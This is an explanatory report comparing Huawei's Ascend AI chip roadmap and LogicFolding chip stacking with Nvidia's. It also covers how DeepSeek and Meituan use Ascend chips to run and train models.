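Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. Better manufacturing at SMIC can provide little of that gain. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 to move to N+4, which should be about 20% denser. To quadruple performance with a 1.2-fold increase in density, Huawei would need a further 3.3-fold improvement from other sources.

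If all of that came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of processor dies, or nearly seven dies the size of the 950's, instead of two. Faster circuits and better designs may reduce that number. Each added die is another part that can fail during packaging, and a failure in a larger package wastes more good silicon and memory.

In September 2026 Huawei said the 960 was ahead of schedule. It now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei says a system of 4,096 of these chips will do up to 8 quintillion 8-bit calculations a second, or about 1.95 quadrillion per chip. That is almost the same speed as an H100, which began shipping in 2022.

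The new date would narrow the gap in one widely used comparison. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, the Rubin, to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. McGuire gave a similar figure for the two companies' best chips. If the 960DT arrives on time and is twice as fast as the 950, Nvidia's chip will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's.

### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on another. A bonding machine lines up the two layers and joins tiny copper pads on their faces directly, without solder. This allows far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack. Signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

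Huawei is applying folding first to the phone chip for its 2026 Mate 90. It reports that folding raised density by 54%, cut power by 41% and raised the top clock speed by 13%. The phone cannot have the power and speed gains at the same time. Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz and at a lower voltage.

Huawei's density figure is not comparable with a foundry's, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of one, while TSMC's and SMIC's figures describe a single layer. By Huawei's count, its phone chips rise from 155 MTr/mm² in 2025 to 238 in 2026, 292 in 2030 and 400 in 2031, which Huawei equates with a 1.4 nm process. The transistors remain in the 5 to 7 nm class. A folded chip can need up to twice as much processed silicon, and it would still use more power and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip. Huawei's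 2025 figure is also hard to compare, because Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 MTr/mm² for SMIC's N+3, the process used for Huawei's 2025 phone chip.

Phone chips are a sensible place to learn chip stacking because they are small and give off little heat. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies when the fab bonds whole wafers together, because it cannot pick out the good dies first. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and fewer than 2% of the stacks would have two good dies. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

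Huawei can practise on a great many phones. It has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, and it is already testing the 2027 version (Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*). The memory maker YMTC already uses this kind of bonding, and export controls do not cover most of the machines for it. Two-layer phone chips therefore look achievable. But Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack logic sooner:

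| Year | Huawei | Density (MTr/mm² of footprint) | Nvidia | Density (MTr/mm² of footprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950, one layer of SMIC N+3 | 113 | Rubin, one layer of TSMC N3P | 224 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970, one layer, probably N+4 | about 137 | Feynman, reportedly with stacked layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 | over 500 |
| 2030 | Ascend 990, the first with LogicFolding | unknown | possibly Feynman's successor | unknown |

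The Feynman figure assumes two layers of A16. Nvidia could use an older process for one of them, which would lower the total, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

### Are Huawei's chips good enough?

Transistor counts may matter less than they seem to, because customers need computing work done and Huawei can improve the whole system that does it. The Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan wrote that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever" in a research note cited in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). He thinks packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, points out that Apple did not lead in processors at first either.

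China can also probably supply the extra electricity if a Chinese company needs twice as many megawatts for the same work. Even McGuire, who thinks Huawei cannot catch up, lists power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

The argument works best for running models, which depends heavily on memory speed. Cunningham compares the 950DT with the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems:

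| Measure | Nvidia's advantage over Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 times |
| Calculation speed on paper, and running models | 3 to 5 times |
| Training frontier models | 8 to 10 times |

By his estimate, the two chips use about the same energy for each token they generate. The price could be competitive too. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which would make the cost of memory bandwidth equal. (Huawei later told customers it was raising the 950DT's price by 60%, which would remove that advantage if the assumed price does not already include the increase.)

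Better software could add to this. As Chinese laboratories use Ascends more, they will find more faults in CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, and Huawei can fix them. The developer community is still small, with 5,270 active each month by Huawei's count.

### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

DeepSeek is the best test of Huawei's chips because it once doubted them. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to CSIS's sources, DeepSeek expected Ascends and their software to take years to become a viable alternative to Nvidia. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each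 user then received about 138 tokens a second (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)).

Much of that speed comes from caching, or storing the results for text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), 97.2% of the input was already cached, so each chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second at full load but computed only 26,000 of them. DeepSeek calculates that a chip brings in about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices. A chip that stayed that busy would earn back $20,000 in about seven weeks, before electricity, server and staff costs.

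These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they include no Nvidia chip under the same load. But they show that a leading laboratory can serve customers quickly, and probably profitably, on Huawei's hardware. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Ascends, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that such a fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran the smaller Flash model. That would cover the 3 to 10 trillion a day he infers from DeepSeek's revenue, though that range excludes its free chat service.

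DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. On paper, they would provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger has today. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training is harder for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for part of V4's training, but nobody has said which part. It may have been fine-tuning or generating practice answers, which are much easier than the main training run.

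Small training jobs do work on Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910Cs for 800 steps without a failed step. That is a useful check on the software, but it tests few of the problems that appear when tens of thousands of chips have to work together.

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is much stronger evidence, because its training run reportedly used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The company says each had less than 80 GB of memory, which Cunningham thinks points to the Ascend 910B or something similar. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10²⁵ calculations (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). Cunningham estimates that the run would take about 33 days at 30% of the chips' rated speed, allowing for interruptions, which makes Meituan's account plausible.

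Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, though failures and inefficient use of the chips could extend this to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips would take about five days. A Chinese laboratory could probably accept the longer run, but it might have more trouble getting the 50,000 to 100,000 chips that he thinks the whole project would need for most of a year. In September 2026, leading Chinese laboratories still trained mostly on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times.

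Huawei's chips are good enough to run excellent models and probably to train them, but Huawei makes too few of them. If four Ascends can do the work of one Nvidia chip, the 1.5 million Huawei makes in 2026 equal 375,000 of Nvidia's, or about 6% of Nvidia's output. At the two-to-one ratio for memory, they equal about 13%. Both figures overstate Huawei's position, because half of its chips are 950PRs, which have slower memory, and many of Nvidia's are Rubins, which are faster than the GB300's chips. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. Even so, it planned to start renting out Ascend 950 computing power to customers abroad on 30 November (*Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, TechNode, 2026).
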